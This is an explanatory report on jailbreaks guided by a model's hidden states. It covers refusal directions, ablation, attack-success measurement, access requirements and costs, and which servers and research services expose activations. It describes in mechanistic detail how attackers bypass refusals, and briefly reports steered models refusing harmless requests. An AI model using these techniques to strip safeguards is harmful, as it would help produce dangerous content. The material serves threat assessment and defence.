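# Jailbreaks guided by a model's hidden states: what access they need and how large the practical threat is

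## What is a jailbreak guided by hidden states?

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to answer a request it would normally refuse. Attackers usually find one by trial and error, judging each attempt by the model's reply. A smaller family of methods uses feedback from inside the model. The attacker runs a model, records its hidden states (the numbers it computes while processing a prompt), and keeps the wordings that push those numbers toward the values that innocent requests produce. The result is a representation-guided text jailbreak, a prompt chosen using a model's internals but sent as ordinary text. For example, *LatentBreak* (2025) replaces words in a harmful request with close equivalents, choosing replacements that move the request's hidden states toward the average for harmless prompts. The finished prompt looks benign but keeps its harmful intent.

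### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds an attention term, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the output of a small neural network that works on the vector alone. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, and repeats the process.

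A token's hidden state, or activation, is the vector it has at a given layer. This vector contains 1,536 numbers in the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and 5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter version (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025, *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*).

Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token's hidden state can reflect the whole prompt. In a chat model, the software wraps each request in a template that adds a few fixed tokens after it to mark the start of the model's turn. Most studies of refusal measure hidden states at these tokens or at the end of the request, just before the answer begins.

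### Refusal and how jailbreaks get round it

Developers first train a chat model to predict text from a very large corpus, then fine-tune it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A common fine-tuning method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its scores guide the chat model's further training. Refusal is therefore a learned behaviour, stored in the same weights as the model's other abilities, and it fails on some inputs.

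*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight jailbreak methods that represent the range fairly well. Some translate the request into a language with little training data, place it in a fictional scenario, put examples of compliance before it, or use persuasion. Others have a language model rewrite the request over several rounds, or run an automated search. The best-known search, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), appends a string of seemingly meaningless characters, called an adversarial suffix, and adjusts it until the model is likely to begin its reply with a phrase of agreement.

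Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, object that GCG targets only a symptom of refusal, the first words of the output. An attacker who can see the model's hidden states could instead target whatever produces the refusal, which is the argument for using hidden states to guide a jailbreak.

### Attack success rate and the judge

Researchers measure a jailbreak's strength by its attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests for which a judge rules that the attack obtained a harmful answer. The same attack can have very different success rates depending on two parts of this definition.

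One is the number of attempts. A common convention counts a request as broken if any of K attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^K, so an attack that works 1% of the time reaches about 60% after 90 tries. Nguyen and colleagues saw a similar effect without a jailbreak. They sent 50 plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model from Meta whose weights anyone can download, and repeated each one a hundred times. A language model acting as judge found a successful answer to none of the requests on a single attempt, but to half of them over the hundred attempts.

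The judge matters even more. It can be a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier, or a language model with a scoring guide. In the same study, the translation attack scored 96.0% when any answer without a refusal phrase counted as a success, and 2.7% when a language model rated how specific and convincing the answer was. Much of the gap came from answers that only translated the request back into English, as did 31 of the 50 answers that the researchers checked from one model.

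*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six widely used judges with human labels. False alarms matter most here because each one counts a failed attack as a success. The best judge splits the harmful request into sub-questions and scores each one. On 330 answers that contained no outright refusals, it wrongly counted 3.9% of the failed attacks as successes. A judge that asks a model for one overall verdict was right in only 64.7% of the cases it called successes. Combining judges does not eliminate these errors. The ensemble used in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), the best of those tried, missed 16.4% of hazardous answers and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. A success rate means little unless the judge is named, and rates from different studies can rarely be compared directly.

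### Why hidden states carry a usable signal

In many chat models, the hidden states for harmful requests lie in a different region from those for harmless ones. Lin, He and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs*, gave several models 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests of similar form and length and recorded the last layer's hidden state at the end of each request. They then reduced these vectors to two dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. In three Llama models, the two sets formed separate clusters. On Llama 2 7B, the two dimensions captured about half of the variation in the data, and differences between the clusters accounted for 86% of that half.

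Plain harmful requests were 85.0 units from the harmless centre on the same map, measured along the line joining the two cluster centres. Failed GCG attacks averaged 72.6 units and successful ones 45.5. The successful prompts were therefore closer to the harmless centre on average, and an attacker with read access tries to exploit this pattern.

In Google's Gemma 7B, however, the two sets overlapped, with only 8% of the variation lying between them, and successful attacks did not reliably move the same way. Lin and colleagues attribute this to weaker safety training in that model. Jailbreak prompts also cluster less neatly than plain requests. *TERM* (2026) plotted several attack families on Llama 3.1 8B and found them spread over different regions, some of them overlapping with benign prompts. The plots are qualitative because the projection method distorts distances, but they are a reason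 not to read too much into a picture with two clusters.

### The refusal direction

The simplest way to turn the clusters into a measurement is to subtract one average from the other. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, did this with 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. Write μ for the mean hidden state on the harmful set and ν for the mean on the harmless set, both at the same layer and token position. Then

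r = μ − ν

is the difference of means. Dividing r by its own length gives a unit vector r̂, the refusal direction. The projection of a prompt's hidden state h on it is the dot product h · r̂, a single number that gives how far the prompt lies along the line from harmless to harmful. Each layer and position yields its own candidate, and Arditi and colleagues kept, for each model, the one that controlled refusal best.

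Suppose hidden states have only two dimensions, the harmful mean is (4, 1), and the harmless mean is (0, 1). The difference is (4, 0), which has length 4, so the unit direction is (1, 0). The harmful mean then scores 4, the harmless mean scores 0, and the midpoint is 2. A harmful request with hidden state (3, 2) scores 3 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 3, which is on the harmful side. The attacker rewords the request, and its hidden state becomes (1, 2), which scores 1 and is on the harmless side. The second coordinate, which might stand for the topic, stays the same.

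A score past the midpoint does not guarantee a harmful answer. Analysts place the midpoint halfway between the harmless and harmful averages, and the network itself does not check scores against it. In the Llama 2 7B measurements, the midpoint only loosely tracked whether attacks succeeded. Successful GCG attacks centred almost exactly halfway, 45.5 from the harmless centre and 45.0 from the harmful one. Failed attempts with PAIR, an attack in which one model rewrites requests aimed at another, centred well past halfway, 37.5 from the harmless centre and 52.9 from the harmful one.

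The score is also a reading from only one place in the network, and later layers still have to act on it. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) reviews ablation studies in which later layers partly compensated when researchers removed an earlier component. A low score also doesn't mean that a prompt's hidden state resembles those of harmless prompts, because it can move closer to them along one axis and far away along others. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) used a statistical measure of how unusual a prompt's internal readings are, and found a median of 7.1 for GCG jailbreaks, compared with 2.7 for both harmless and ordinary harmful prompts.

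Finally, a model can stop refusing without giving a harmful answer. Rewording a prompt can remove its harmful meaning along with the refusal. Lin and colleagues found that prompts pushed too far drew off-topic replies, such as a joke. Cakar and colleagues optimised suffixes to suppress the refusal direction in Llama 2 7B and first measured success by checking replies against a list of refusal phrases. By this measure, the best suffix succeeded on 91% of test requests, but 39% counted as successes with no attack at all. The same suffix succeeded on only 1% according to HarmBench, a classifier that checks whether the answer actually shows the harmful behaviour.

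### Choosing words and changing hidden states

In the worked example, the attacker changed the words and the model computed a new hidden state. Someone who controls the run can instead overwrite the state and leave the words unchanged. Directional ablation subtracts the state's component along (1, 0), so the first coordinate becomes 0 whatever the request was, and (3, 2) becomes (0, 2). The opposite operation adds the difference vector, so a harmless request at (0, 2) becomes (4, 2).

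Arditi and colleagues carried out both interventions on 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Unmodified, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Ablating the direction at every layer and token sharply reduced refusals and led to unsafe answers. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests; one declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the ground that yoga can be dangerous. These experiments are the reason for treating the direction as more than a correlate of refusal, since removing or adding it changed whether the models refused. The ablation can also be made permanent by editing the model's weights.

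Both interventions need write access, the ability to alter hidden states or weights while the model runs, which a customer typing into a chat window does not have. For guided text, the attacker only needs to see hidden states, and only on the model used to prepare the prompt. Anyone can then paste the prompt into any other model, though it may not work there. Transfer is the success on a target model of a prompt prepared on a different source model.

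Prompts give an attacker less control than editing hidden states directly, though, because text can only produce hidden states that some sequence of tokens leads to. To test how much this matters, Wollschläger and colleagues found a second refusal direction that barely interacts with the difference of means, and trained suffixes to suppress it in Google's Gemma 2 2B. The suffixes lowered the activation along that direction and broke refusals 36% of the time, about as often as ablating it. This suggests that text can suppress at least some refusal directions.

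Cakar and colleagues found evidence to the contrary. By the HarmBench judge's scoring, ablation produced harmful answers to 62% of requests, while none of their guided suffixes exceeded 4%. Their search was short, and a longer one might narrow this large gap. Neither result establishes how guided text compares with text written without using the hidden states.

### Where the idea came from

Work on hidden states and refusal began as an attempt to make models more transparent. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) proposed studying a network through the overall pattern of its activations, whereas earlier work had mostly traced individual neurons and circuits. It divided the field into *reading*, which locates a concept such as honesty or harmfulness in the hidden states, and *control*, which alters the states to change behaviour. The same distinction separates using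 hidden states to guide text from changing the activations directly.

In one test directly about jailbreaks, Zou and colleagues used the hidden states of Vicuna 13B, an early open chat model, to distinguish harmful instructions from harmless ones with over 90% accuracy. The accuracy held when they attached a suffix that defeated the model's refusals in the vast majority of cases, so the model was complying with requests that its hidden states still distinguished as harmful. They then used the harmfulness signal as a defense. Amplifying it during the run raised the refusal rate under suffix attack from 16% to 83%, but lowered the share of harmless instructions the model followed from 98% to 92%. Changing hidden states can also weaken refusals. Pushing Llama 2 13B's hidden states toward happiness raised its compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 100%.

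In 2024, Arditi and colleagues focused on refusal and on a single direction per model. In Qwen 1.8B, a suffix that bypassed refusal reduced the expression of the refusal direction to roughly the level of harmless requests, while random suffixes of the same length left it high. The parts of the network that write most strongly to this direction had shifted their attention from the instruction to the suffix. The researchers acknowledge that they studied only one suffix on one small model, but the result connected a prompt's wording to the internal signal. The same year, Lin and colleagues chose text with the goal of moving the hidden state toward the harmless cluster.

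The finding on Qwen seems to clash with the one on Vicuna, where the suffix left the internal signal intact, probably because the two groups measured different things. Arditi and colleagues had already cautioned that their direction might represent "harm" or "danger" as much as refusal. Zhao and colleagues (2025), whose work *Minionese* (2026) summarises, then extracted a harmfulness direction at the instruction and a separate refusal direction at the tokens after it. They showed that a jailbreak can suppress refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

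*HARC* (2026) found that jailbreaks differ in which of the two signals they affect. A role-play prompt suppressed the refusal signal but did not affect the harmfulness signal. PAIR drove the harmfulness signal below zero while the refusal signal stayed active. An attack that disguises the request as code suppressed both. With the role-play prompt and PAIR, both signals came back strongly after the answer had started, too late to change its course. A jailbreak can therefore work without a low refusal score before the answer starts.

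Researchers still disagree about whether refusal has a single direction. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for directions by optimisation instead of averaging. In every model they tried, they found cones of up to five dimensions in which any direction could switch refusal on or off. They also found several directions that operate nearly independently of one another. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of incomplete questions and of tasks beyond the model's abilities. The directions differed, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 would mean identical). Yet adding any of them had almost the same effect on how often the model refused, and the choice of direction mainly changed the style of refusal. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals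 but left 30 to 50% of refusals in several of the other categories.

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) reached a compatible result on two small models in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*. One direction was enough to control refusals that came from safety training, and several different directions worked about equally well. Five dimensions were not enough to control refusals that came from an instruction to refuse everything.

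These results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Young points out that refusal can occupy several dimensions even if an attacker needs to remove only one. The difference of means is still a usable measure of safety refusals, the kind a jailbreak has to get past, at least in the open-weight models on which researchers have tried it. Arditi and colleagues warned that their result might not apply to larger proprietary models.

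## What must an attacker hold to read hidden states?

To read hidden states, an attacker must be able to copy the vectors a model computes as it runs. This usually requires having the weights, because a chatbot or an API (a service that lets other programs send requests to a model) normally returns only text, although some serving software can also return activations. Access to hidden states falls between seeing only the model's replies and having full control of its weights.

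### The ladder of access

| Access | What the attacker gets | What it usually takes |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | The model's replies | An account with a chatbot or API |
| Token probabilities | Scores for some or all possible next tokens | A provider that returns them, or the weights |
| Hidden states | The vectors at each layer and token | The weights, or serving software that returns the vectors |
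| Gradients | How any internal or output value would respond to a small change in the input | The weights, plus extra memory |
| Write access | The ability to change hidden states or weights | The weights; a fine-tuning service gives a limited form |

Token probabilities are closely related to hidden states. The model takes the last token's final hidden state h, multiplies it by a matrix W, adds a vector b, and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

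p = softmax(Wh + b)

The probabilities therefore carry information about one hidden state but do not directly show the earlier layers. Providers also differ in how many probabilities they return, if any.

Anyone who downloads a model's weights gets hidden states, gradients and write access, so an attacker who has one normally has all three. Write access can be the easiest to use. Russinovich (2026) notes in *Fool's Gold* that removing refusal takes minutes on consumer hardware and needs no gradients.

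An attacker can also have one of these kinds of access without the others. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model through an API, which changes the weights without showing the customer any hidden states. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists such services alongside open weights as ways to gain control of a model. A service that returned hidden states but kept the weights private would give read access without gradients or write access.

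### What "white-box" covers

Security researchers usually call access white-box if the attacker sees the model's internals, black-box if they see only its text output, and grey-box if they see something in between, such as token probabilities. But researchers draw the boundaries in different places.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers with different levels of access in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Their white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters, can observe its internal states, and can compute gradients of any internal or output value. They class an attacker who sees a score for every possible next token, but nothing inside the model, as black-box.

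Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), who classified 116 jailbreak attacks in a survey of security for AI agents, would also call this attacker white-box, because they use the term for access to any privileged signal, whether parameters, gradients, token scores, attention scores or hidden states. Their category of "representation-aware" attacks includes both attacks that read a model's internals and attacks that modify them. One uses attention scores to guide the wording of a dialogue, while another removes the refusal direction from the model.

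NIST's main definition of a white-box attack requires the attacker to have full knowledge of the system, including the training data. It classes an attacker who has the parameters but not the training data as grey-box. By that standard, most people who download an open-weight model are grey-box attackers, since developers rarely publish the data. But in its chapter on generative AI, NIST says that open-weight models offer "ready white-box access".

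*Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest definition of a white-box attacker, as someone who can run the model locally, change any parameter, fine-tune the model and see its training data. The paper gives Llama and Gemma as typical cases, although Meta and Google have released those models' weights without the training data.

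A text jailbreak guided by hidden states requires only read access to the model's internals. The attacker doesn't need the training data and sometimes doesn't need gradients. A provider told that an attack is "white-box" could therefore easily overestimate what the attacker must obtain.

The label also doesn't specify which model the attacker can see inside. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) lists access to the source model and to the target model separately. Of the 20 methods it compares, seven need the target's internals and three need only its replies. The other ten are no-box, meaning the attacker gets no feedback from the target while preparing the prompt, but seven of these need white-box access to a different model. GCG appears in both groups of seven because its basic form needs the target's internals, while another form prepares suffixes on other models and uses them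 on a target the attacker has never queried. The paper's own attack needs full access to a public model and none to the private fine-tunes it targets.

### Guidance without gradients

A gradient gives the rate at which a chosen number, such as a refusal score, changes as the input changes. To compute it, software runs a forward pass, which processes the prompt as usual, and then a backward pass, which works back from the score to the input. The gradient is only an approximate guide to which token swaps would lower the score, because text can only change in whole tokens. *Revisiting JBShield* explains that even GCG uses gradients only to narrow down the candidates, and then runs the model on a sample of them to find the best. An attacker without gradients can still test candidates by running the model on them.

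The hidden-state signal doesn't require gradients. Computing a refusal direction takes only forward passes on a few hundred prompts and a subtraction. The signal also isn't tied to one search method. Lin and colleagues used the same hidden-state objective with both GCG, which uses gradients, and AutoDAN, a genetic algorithm that produces variations on a prompt, scores them and keeps the best.

AutoDAN also shows how loosely researchers use the white-box label. In its original form, it scores prompts by the model's loss, which is computed from token probabilities. An attacker could run it without seeing any hidden states if the service gave the probability of a reply the attacker chose.

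*Activation-Guided Local Editing for Jailbreaking Attacks* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes AGILE, the clearest case of an attack guided by forward passes alone. A language model first rewrites the harmful request in an elaborate fictional style. AGILE then tries small edits, runs the source model on each version, and reads the last layer's hidden state at the last token. Two small classifiers use that vector to estimate whether the model will refuse and whether it represents the prompt as malicious, and AGILE keeps the edits that score best. Training the classifiers requires labelled hidden states but no gradients through the language model.

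AGILE also reads attention scores to decide where to edit, but these matter little. When Wang and colleagues chose the positions at random, the attack success rate, as judged by a GPT model, fell by at most 6.5 percentage points on any of six models. An attacker therefore needs to read only one vector per prompt for this part of the attack.

Using hidden states from several layers can make an attack more successful. Tan and colleagues also search by trial and error, scoring each variation by its hidden states at several layers of the public model. On one fine-tune of Llama 2 7B, their best selection of layers gave a success rate of 66%, compared with 59% for the last layer alone, according to the HarmBench classifier. However, their attack relied on gradients indirectly, because they used GCG, a gradient-based method, to produce the prompts from which the scoring was learned. In principle,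 an attacker could get such prompts from a method that needs no gradients.

A provider that blocked gradients but exposed hidden states would still give attackers a usable signal. Gradients may not even be much of an advantage. Nasr and colleagues consider current gradient-based attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly on text. Against RPO, a defence that adds a protective prompt, their gradient attack succeeded on 96% of requests, while an attack that used reinforcement learning, with only a score as feedback, succeeded on 98%.

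### Memory and storage

The main hardware requirement is enough memory to hold the weights, which is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used for each. At 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per parameter:

8 billion × 2 bytes = 16 GB

753 billion × 2 bytes ≈ 1.5 TB

An 8-billion-parameter model fits comfortably on one Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation graphics card (GPU) with 48 GB of memory. GLM-5.2 is one of the largest open-weight models, and its weights alone would fill 32 of those cards, or 19 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips with 80 GB each. Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, would need 5.6 TB at the same precision of two bytes per parameter.

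Compressing the models to 4 bits per parameter reduces these figures to 4 GB for the 8-billion-parameter model and about 377 GB for GLM-5.2. A compressed model's hidden states differ slightly from the original's, but attacks on it can still work. Cai and colleagues generated jailbreak prompts, including some made with GCG, on compressed versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen 1.5.

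Computing gradients takes more memory than reading hidden states. The backward pass reuses intermediate values from the forward pass, so the software must store or recompute them. An attacker who only reads hidden states can copy the vectors they need and discard the rest.

The vectors themselves take up little space. For a 1,000-token prompt in a model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, at 2 bytes per number, storing everything takes

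32 × 1,000 × 4,096 × 2 bytes ≈ 262 MB.

The hidden states for the last token alone take about 262 KB across all layers, and 8 KB at a single layer. For the 256 prompts behind one of Arditi and colleagues' refusal directions, the last-token states would take about 67 MB across all layers. Storage is even less of a concern in larger models because, in a standard design, parameters grow roughly with the square of the vector width, while hidden states grow only in proportion to it.

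### Running time and who can afford it

Wang and colleagues timed AGILE on the 200 harmful requests in the HarmBench test set, using one RTX A6000 GPU. Training the guidance classifiers took about 26 minutes. The full run took about 26 hours, or just under 8 minutes per request. A version that leaves out the invented conversation leading up to each request took 8.4 hours and had similar success rates.

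Other attacks were at least as fast. AutoDAN took 7.5 hours on the same test, and Crescendo, which works through ordinary conversation, took 4.2 hours. Wang and colleagues describe the shorter version of AGILE as nearly twice as fast as AutoDAN, but they count only the 4.7 hours it spent on editing. With preparation included, it was slightly slower than AutoDAN.

Tan and colleagues report about 3 minutes per prompt on Llama 2 7B, compared with about 10 for GCG, but this excludes one-time preparation. The classifiers that guide their search train in 2 to 3 minutes on an ordinary processor. To get the training examples, the researchers ran GCG on 400 harmful requests, which at 10 minutes each would take about 67 hours. They also fine-tuned several copies of the model, at about 45 minutes each on eight H100s, though they point out that an attacker could download suitable fine-tunes instead.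 An attacker does this preparation once per source model, so it matters less to someone who wants many prompts.

These times are too short to protect a model. Researchers routinely run GCG, which can take about 256,000 queries to produce one short suffix by Nasr and colleagues' count. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence offers no true security if a cluster of GPUs can overcome it in 24 hours. AGILE needed only slightly more than 24 hours on a single GPU for 200 requests.

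One person with a good workstation GPU and some programming skill can therefore run a guided attack on models of up to about 9 billion parameters, the largest that Wang and colleagues attacked directly. At around 70 billion, an attacker needs several data-centre GPUs or a compressed copy of the model. Tan and colleagues ran their attack on two Llama models of this size. Wang and colleagues lacked the computing resources to attack such models directly, so they tested their 70-billion-parameter targets only with prompts prepared on a smaller model.

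Results at these sizes do not show how much computing power an attack on GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 would need. A forward pass takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so the same search takes about nine times as much computation on a 70-billion-parameter model as on an 8-billion one. This rule is less useful for the largest open models, many of which are mixtures of experts that use only some of their weights for each token. That reduces the computation, but the attacker still has to store all the weights, usually across several machines. A model with stronger safety training might also require a longer search. Even for small models, the published figures are rough. Wang and colleagues ran each experiment only once because of the cost, so they could not measure how much the results vary.

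A company, a well-funded laboratory or someone willing to rent a cluster can realistically run a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, but most individuals cannot. Extra hardware does not help with a closed model, because the attacker has no weights to run. In both cases, the cheaper option is to prepare prompts on a small open model and hope that they transfer.

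## Which deployments let someone inspect activations?

Leaving aside theft and leaks, an attacker can read a model's activations only by running the model or by using a service whose operator shares them.

### Downloaded open-weight models

Downloading an open-weight model gives a user full read and write access, and the developer can't see how they use it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares this with a model behind an API, where the developer can check who its customers are, monitor for misuse and enforce a usage policy. A developer can publish input and output filters alongside an open-weight model, but users can switch them off.

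Developers also cannot take back an open-weight release. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a closed model, after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues note that the company could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people were downloading over 3 million times a month. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review backed by over 30 countries and international organisations, adds that sites such as Hugging Face can remove a model from their pages. This stops many casual misusers, but determined ones can find copies elsewhere. The developer also cannot make anyone install a safer version.

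The best open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones, and the gap is shrinking, according to a November update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). The 2026 report gives the same estimate and cites a 39-benchmark index from the research group Epoch AI. Casper and colleagues put the lag at 6 to 12 months, citing work from 2024 and 2025. These estimates all use data from 2025 or earlier, so they are only a rough guide to the gap at the end of 2026.

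The lag is also measured by test scores, so it is weak evidence of how well a model refuses harmful requests. It applies to the largest open models, which few individuals can run.

### Inference servers and vLLM's extraction feature

A company that runs an open-weight model for its staff or customers usually loads it into an inference server, a program that keeps the model in memory and answers many users' requests at once. The server's administrators have the weights, so in principle they can read and change anything in the model. But developers build these programs for speed, and a standard server normally discards hidden states after using them.

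vLLM, one of the most popular open-source inference servers, gained a built-in way to save hidden states in March 2026. Its developers wanted it for speculative decoding, a method of generating text faster. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them, which can make generation two to five times as fast. As Schmitt-Ulms explains in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, the guesses improve if the draft model can also see the large model's hidden states from several layers. Training a draft model to use them takes a large collection of hidden states. Developers had been getting these from a less optimised library, whose results could differ slightly from vLLM's, or by heavily modifying vLLM itself.

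Schmitt-Ulms submitted the feature under the username fynnsu, in *Add hidden states extraction system* (2026), and the project merged it on 2 March. It first appeared in version 0.18.0.

vLLM could already pass hidden states to a draft model, so the feature adds a dummy draft model that makes no guesses. The dummy stores the hidden states it receives in the memory that vLLM uses to cache attention data, and a second component, the connector, copies them to disk. An operator must configure both components when starting the server, and can choose which layers to save. According to the feature's documentation, vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction*, the operator must also turn off chunked prefill, which processes long prompts in pieces. A company is therefore unlikely to enable extraction by accident, and a customer cannot enable it from outside.

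With extraction on, the server saves the prompt's tokens and their hidden states at the chosen layers to a separate file for each request. The response includes the file's path but not its contents, which Schmitt-Ulms explains can be too large to send back. The hidden states take about 268 MB for a prompt of 8,192 tokens with four layers saved from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model.

A remote customer therefore gets the model's reply and the location of a file on the server, but can't read the file without access to the server's storage. A training program running on the same machine might have that access. The feature appears to be intended for such programs, since the documentation recommends saving to a memory-backed folder when the client deletes the files soon after use. An operator could also build a service that sends the files to customers, but this would take a second deliberate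 decision.

File size would be little obstacle to an attacker, however, since AGILE needs only one vector per prompt. Even the full four-layer file for a 100-token request would be about 3.3 MB. The server's configuration and the limits on who can open its files keep the hidden states from a remote customer.

The first version of the feature saved hidden states only for the prompt. According to the current documentation, a request can also save them for generated tokens. This adds little for methods like AGILE, which use only the prompt's hidden states.

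A vLLM operator can also let clients choose where the server saves their files. This option is off by default, and if a client specifies a path anyway, vLLM ignores it and issues a warning. The documentation advises operators to enable the option only for trusted clients, because a client could use a custom path to write anywhere on the server. This advice is meant to protect the server's files and doesn't address what a client might learn from hidden states. The documentation for version 0.22.0 describes extraction without the option or the advice, so the developers added both later.

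A security flaw in the feature let users crash the server, but it also gave them no way to read activations or anyone's data. OSV's *GHSA-83vm-p52w-f9pw* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, says the crash occurred when extraction was on and a request used penalty parameters. The entry rates the flaw as medium severity, with a high impact on availability and none on confidentiality.

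### Other ways to read from a server

vLLM's feature gives read access only. Ko and Chen (2026), in *vLLM.hook*, present a plug-in from IBM that also reads attention scores and changes activations while the server runs. Based on a survey of over 600 conference papers, they estimate that vLLM's built-in extraction covers about 12% of what researchers want to do with model internals.

Changing activations this way slows the model very little. In a test on Microsoft's small Phi-3 model, a run took 2.71 seconds with the plug-in altering activations and 2.67 seconds without it. The same change took 25.1 seconds in a library that researchers commonly use. Operators also have a legitimate reason to install such tools, because they can use hidden states and attention scores to detect attacks. Ko and Chen's detector looks for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the material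 a model reads. It added about 1% to the running time, while a second call to the model added 9%. If more companies adopt these defences, more servers will have software that can read a model's internals, but customers won't see the readings unless the company shares them.

Large organisations can inspect the activations of very large models. Goodfire, a company that builds tools for studying how AI models work internally, modified an inference server to run Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. The company collected 3 billion activations overnight and could change activations while the model was reasoning.

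Unlike vLLM, SGLang, another open-source inference server, can include hidden states in its response if the operator starts it with a particular option. A user's test in the discussion of Dutch-voyage's *Fix wrong indexing for hidden states when prefix-cache take effect* (2025) illustrates this. A remote customer of such a server could receive hidden states directly, unless other software removed them on the way.

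### Rented GPUs and managed endpoints

Someone who rents a GPU and loads an open-weight model onto it has the same read and write access to its activations as on their own computer. The cloud company can log account activity and end the rental, but it sees much less of what users ask than a chatbot provider does. A customer who loses the account can load the same weights elsewhere.

With a managed endpoint, the provider loads the open-weight model, runs the server and sells access through an API, so the customer never handles the weights. The customer receives hidden states only if the server returns them and the API passes them on.

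In May 2026, *Preserve hidden state fields in chat completions* (satojandro, 2026) proposed a change to the API software of NEAR AI, which offers access to AI models. The customer who submitted it wanted activations from each layer for interpretability research. The software dropped response fields it did not recognise, so it would have removed hidden states even if a server had returned them. The change would have kept those fields and let customers request particular layers. A NEAR AI maintainer replied that it would have no effect because no server behind the API had the option to return hidden states switched on, and asked what the researcher wanted the feature for.

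This is only one provider, and others may configure their servers differently. A provider that returned hidden states could still log each customer's requests and close accounts. For an unmodified public model, returning hidden states would mainly save customers the trouble of running the model themselves. The exposure would be more serious if the endpoint also served a company's private fine-tune, because outsiders would have no other way to read that model's hidden states.

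### Chat products built on open-weight models

A company can build a chatbot on an open-weight model without exposing any hidden states. Customers send text to the company's server and get text back, as they would with a closed model. But they can download the public base model and examine it on their own hardware.

How useful this is to an attacker depends on how closely the two copies match. A hidden state depends on the weights and on all the text so far, which can be written as

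h = f(θ, s, x),

where θ is the weights, s is the system prompt (instructions that the company places before the conversation) and x is the user's text. Since each token can attend to earlier ones, the system prompt affects the hidden states of everything the user types. If the company uses the public weights unchanged and the attacker can guess the system prompt, the attacker's copy will produce nearly the same hidden states as the product. Compression and rounding can still cause small differences.

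If the company has fine-tuned the model, its weights differ from the public version's, and a harmful request may produce different hidden states. The public model can still be a useful guide, and Tan and colleagues' attack on private fine-tunes is based on this idea. Bengio and colleagues warn that companies building on open-weight models inherit their flaws, including vulnerability to adversarial attacks.

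The company may also filter users' prompts and the model's answers. These filters run outside the model, so an attacker can't study them by downloading the weights. The company can log a jailbreak attempt and ban the account, but it sees only the prompts that reach its server, so an attacker can test thousands of candidates privately and submit only the best one.

### Research services

Some research services run open models remotely and let users examine their internals. The largest public effort is the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which Northeastern University developed with US government funding. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, its users can examine and change every step of a model's computation, whereas users of services such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can only send inputs and receive outputs.

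NDIF says its users can access activations, gradients and parameters through NNsight, a free Python package. *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists the available models, including the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, whose weights take up 810 GB at two bytes per parameter. Few individuals could run a model of that size, so NDIF removes an obstacle to inspecting it for both researchers and attackers.

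NDIF describes who may use its service in two slightly different ways. *Get Started* offers a free API key to people who register and calls NDIF's models "open for public use". *The Fabric* limits the government-funded computing to research and educational users who have a US affiliation or a collaborator with one. The second description is probably the actual rule, since it is more specific. Either way, experiments run on NDIF's computers under a user's key, so NDIF can log them and cancel the key. Anyone in the world can also use NNsight on their own hardware, where NDIF has no such control.

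Neuronpedia is a website for exploring the internals of open models, including small ones such as GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B. Visitors can enter text and see which features it activates. These features come from sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden state into components that people can often interpret. Visitors can also steer a model by changing its activations. Neuronpedia's *API and Exports* describes a public API for features and activations.

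Neuronpedia stores the activations from some searches and steering experiments so that results load quickly, according to its *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use*, last updated in January 2025. It can ban abusive users, but in the same policy it invites privacy-conscious visitors to sign up with a throwaway GitHub account, so a banned user could easily return. This matters little for the smallest models, which people can run on an ordinary computer anyway.

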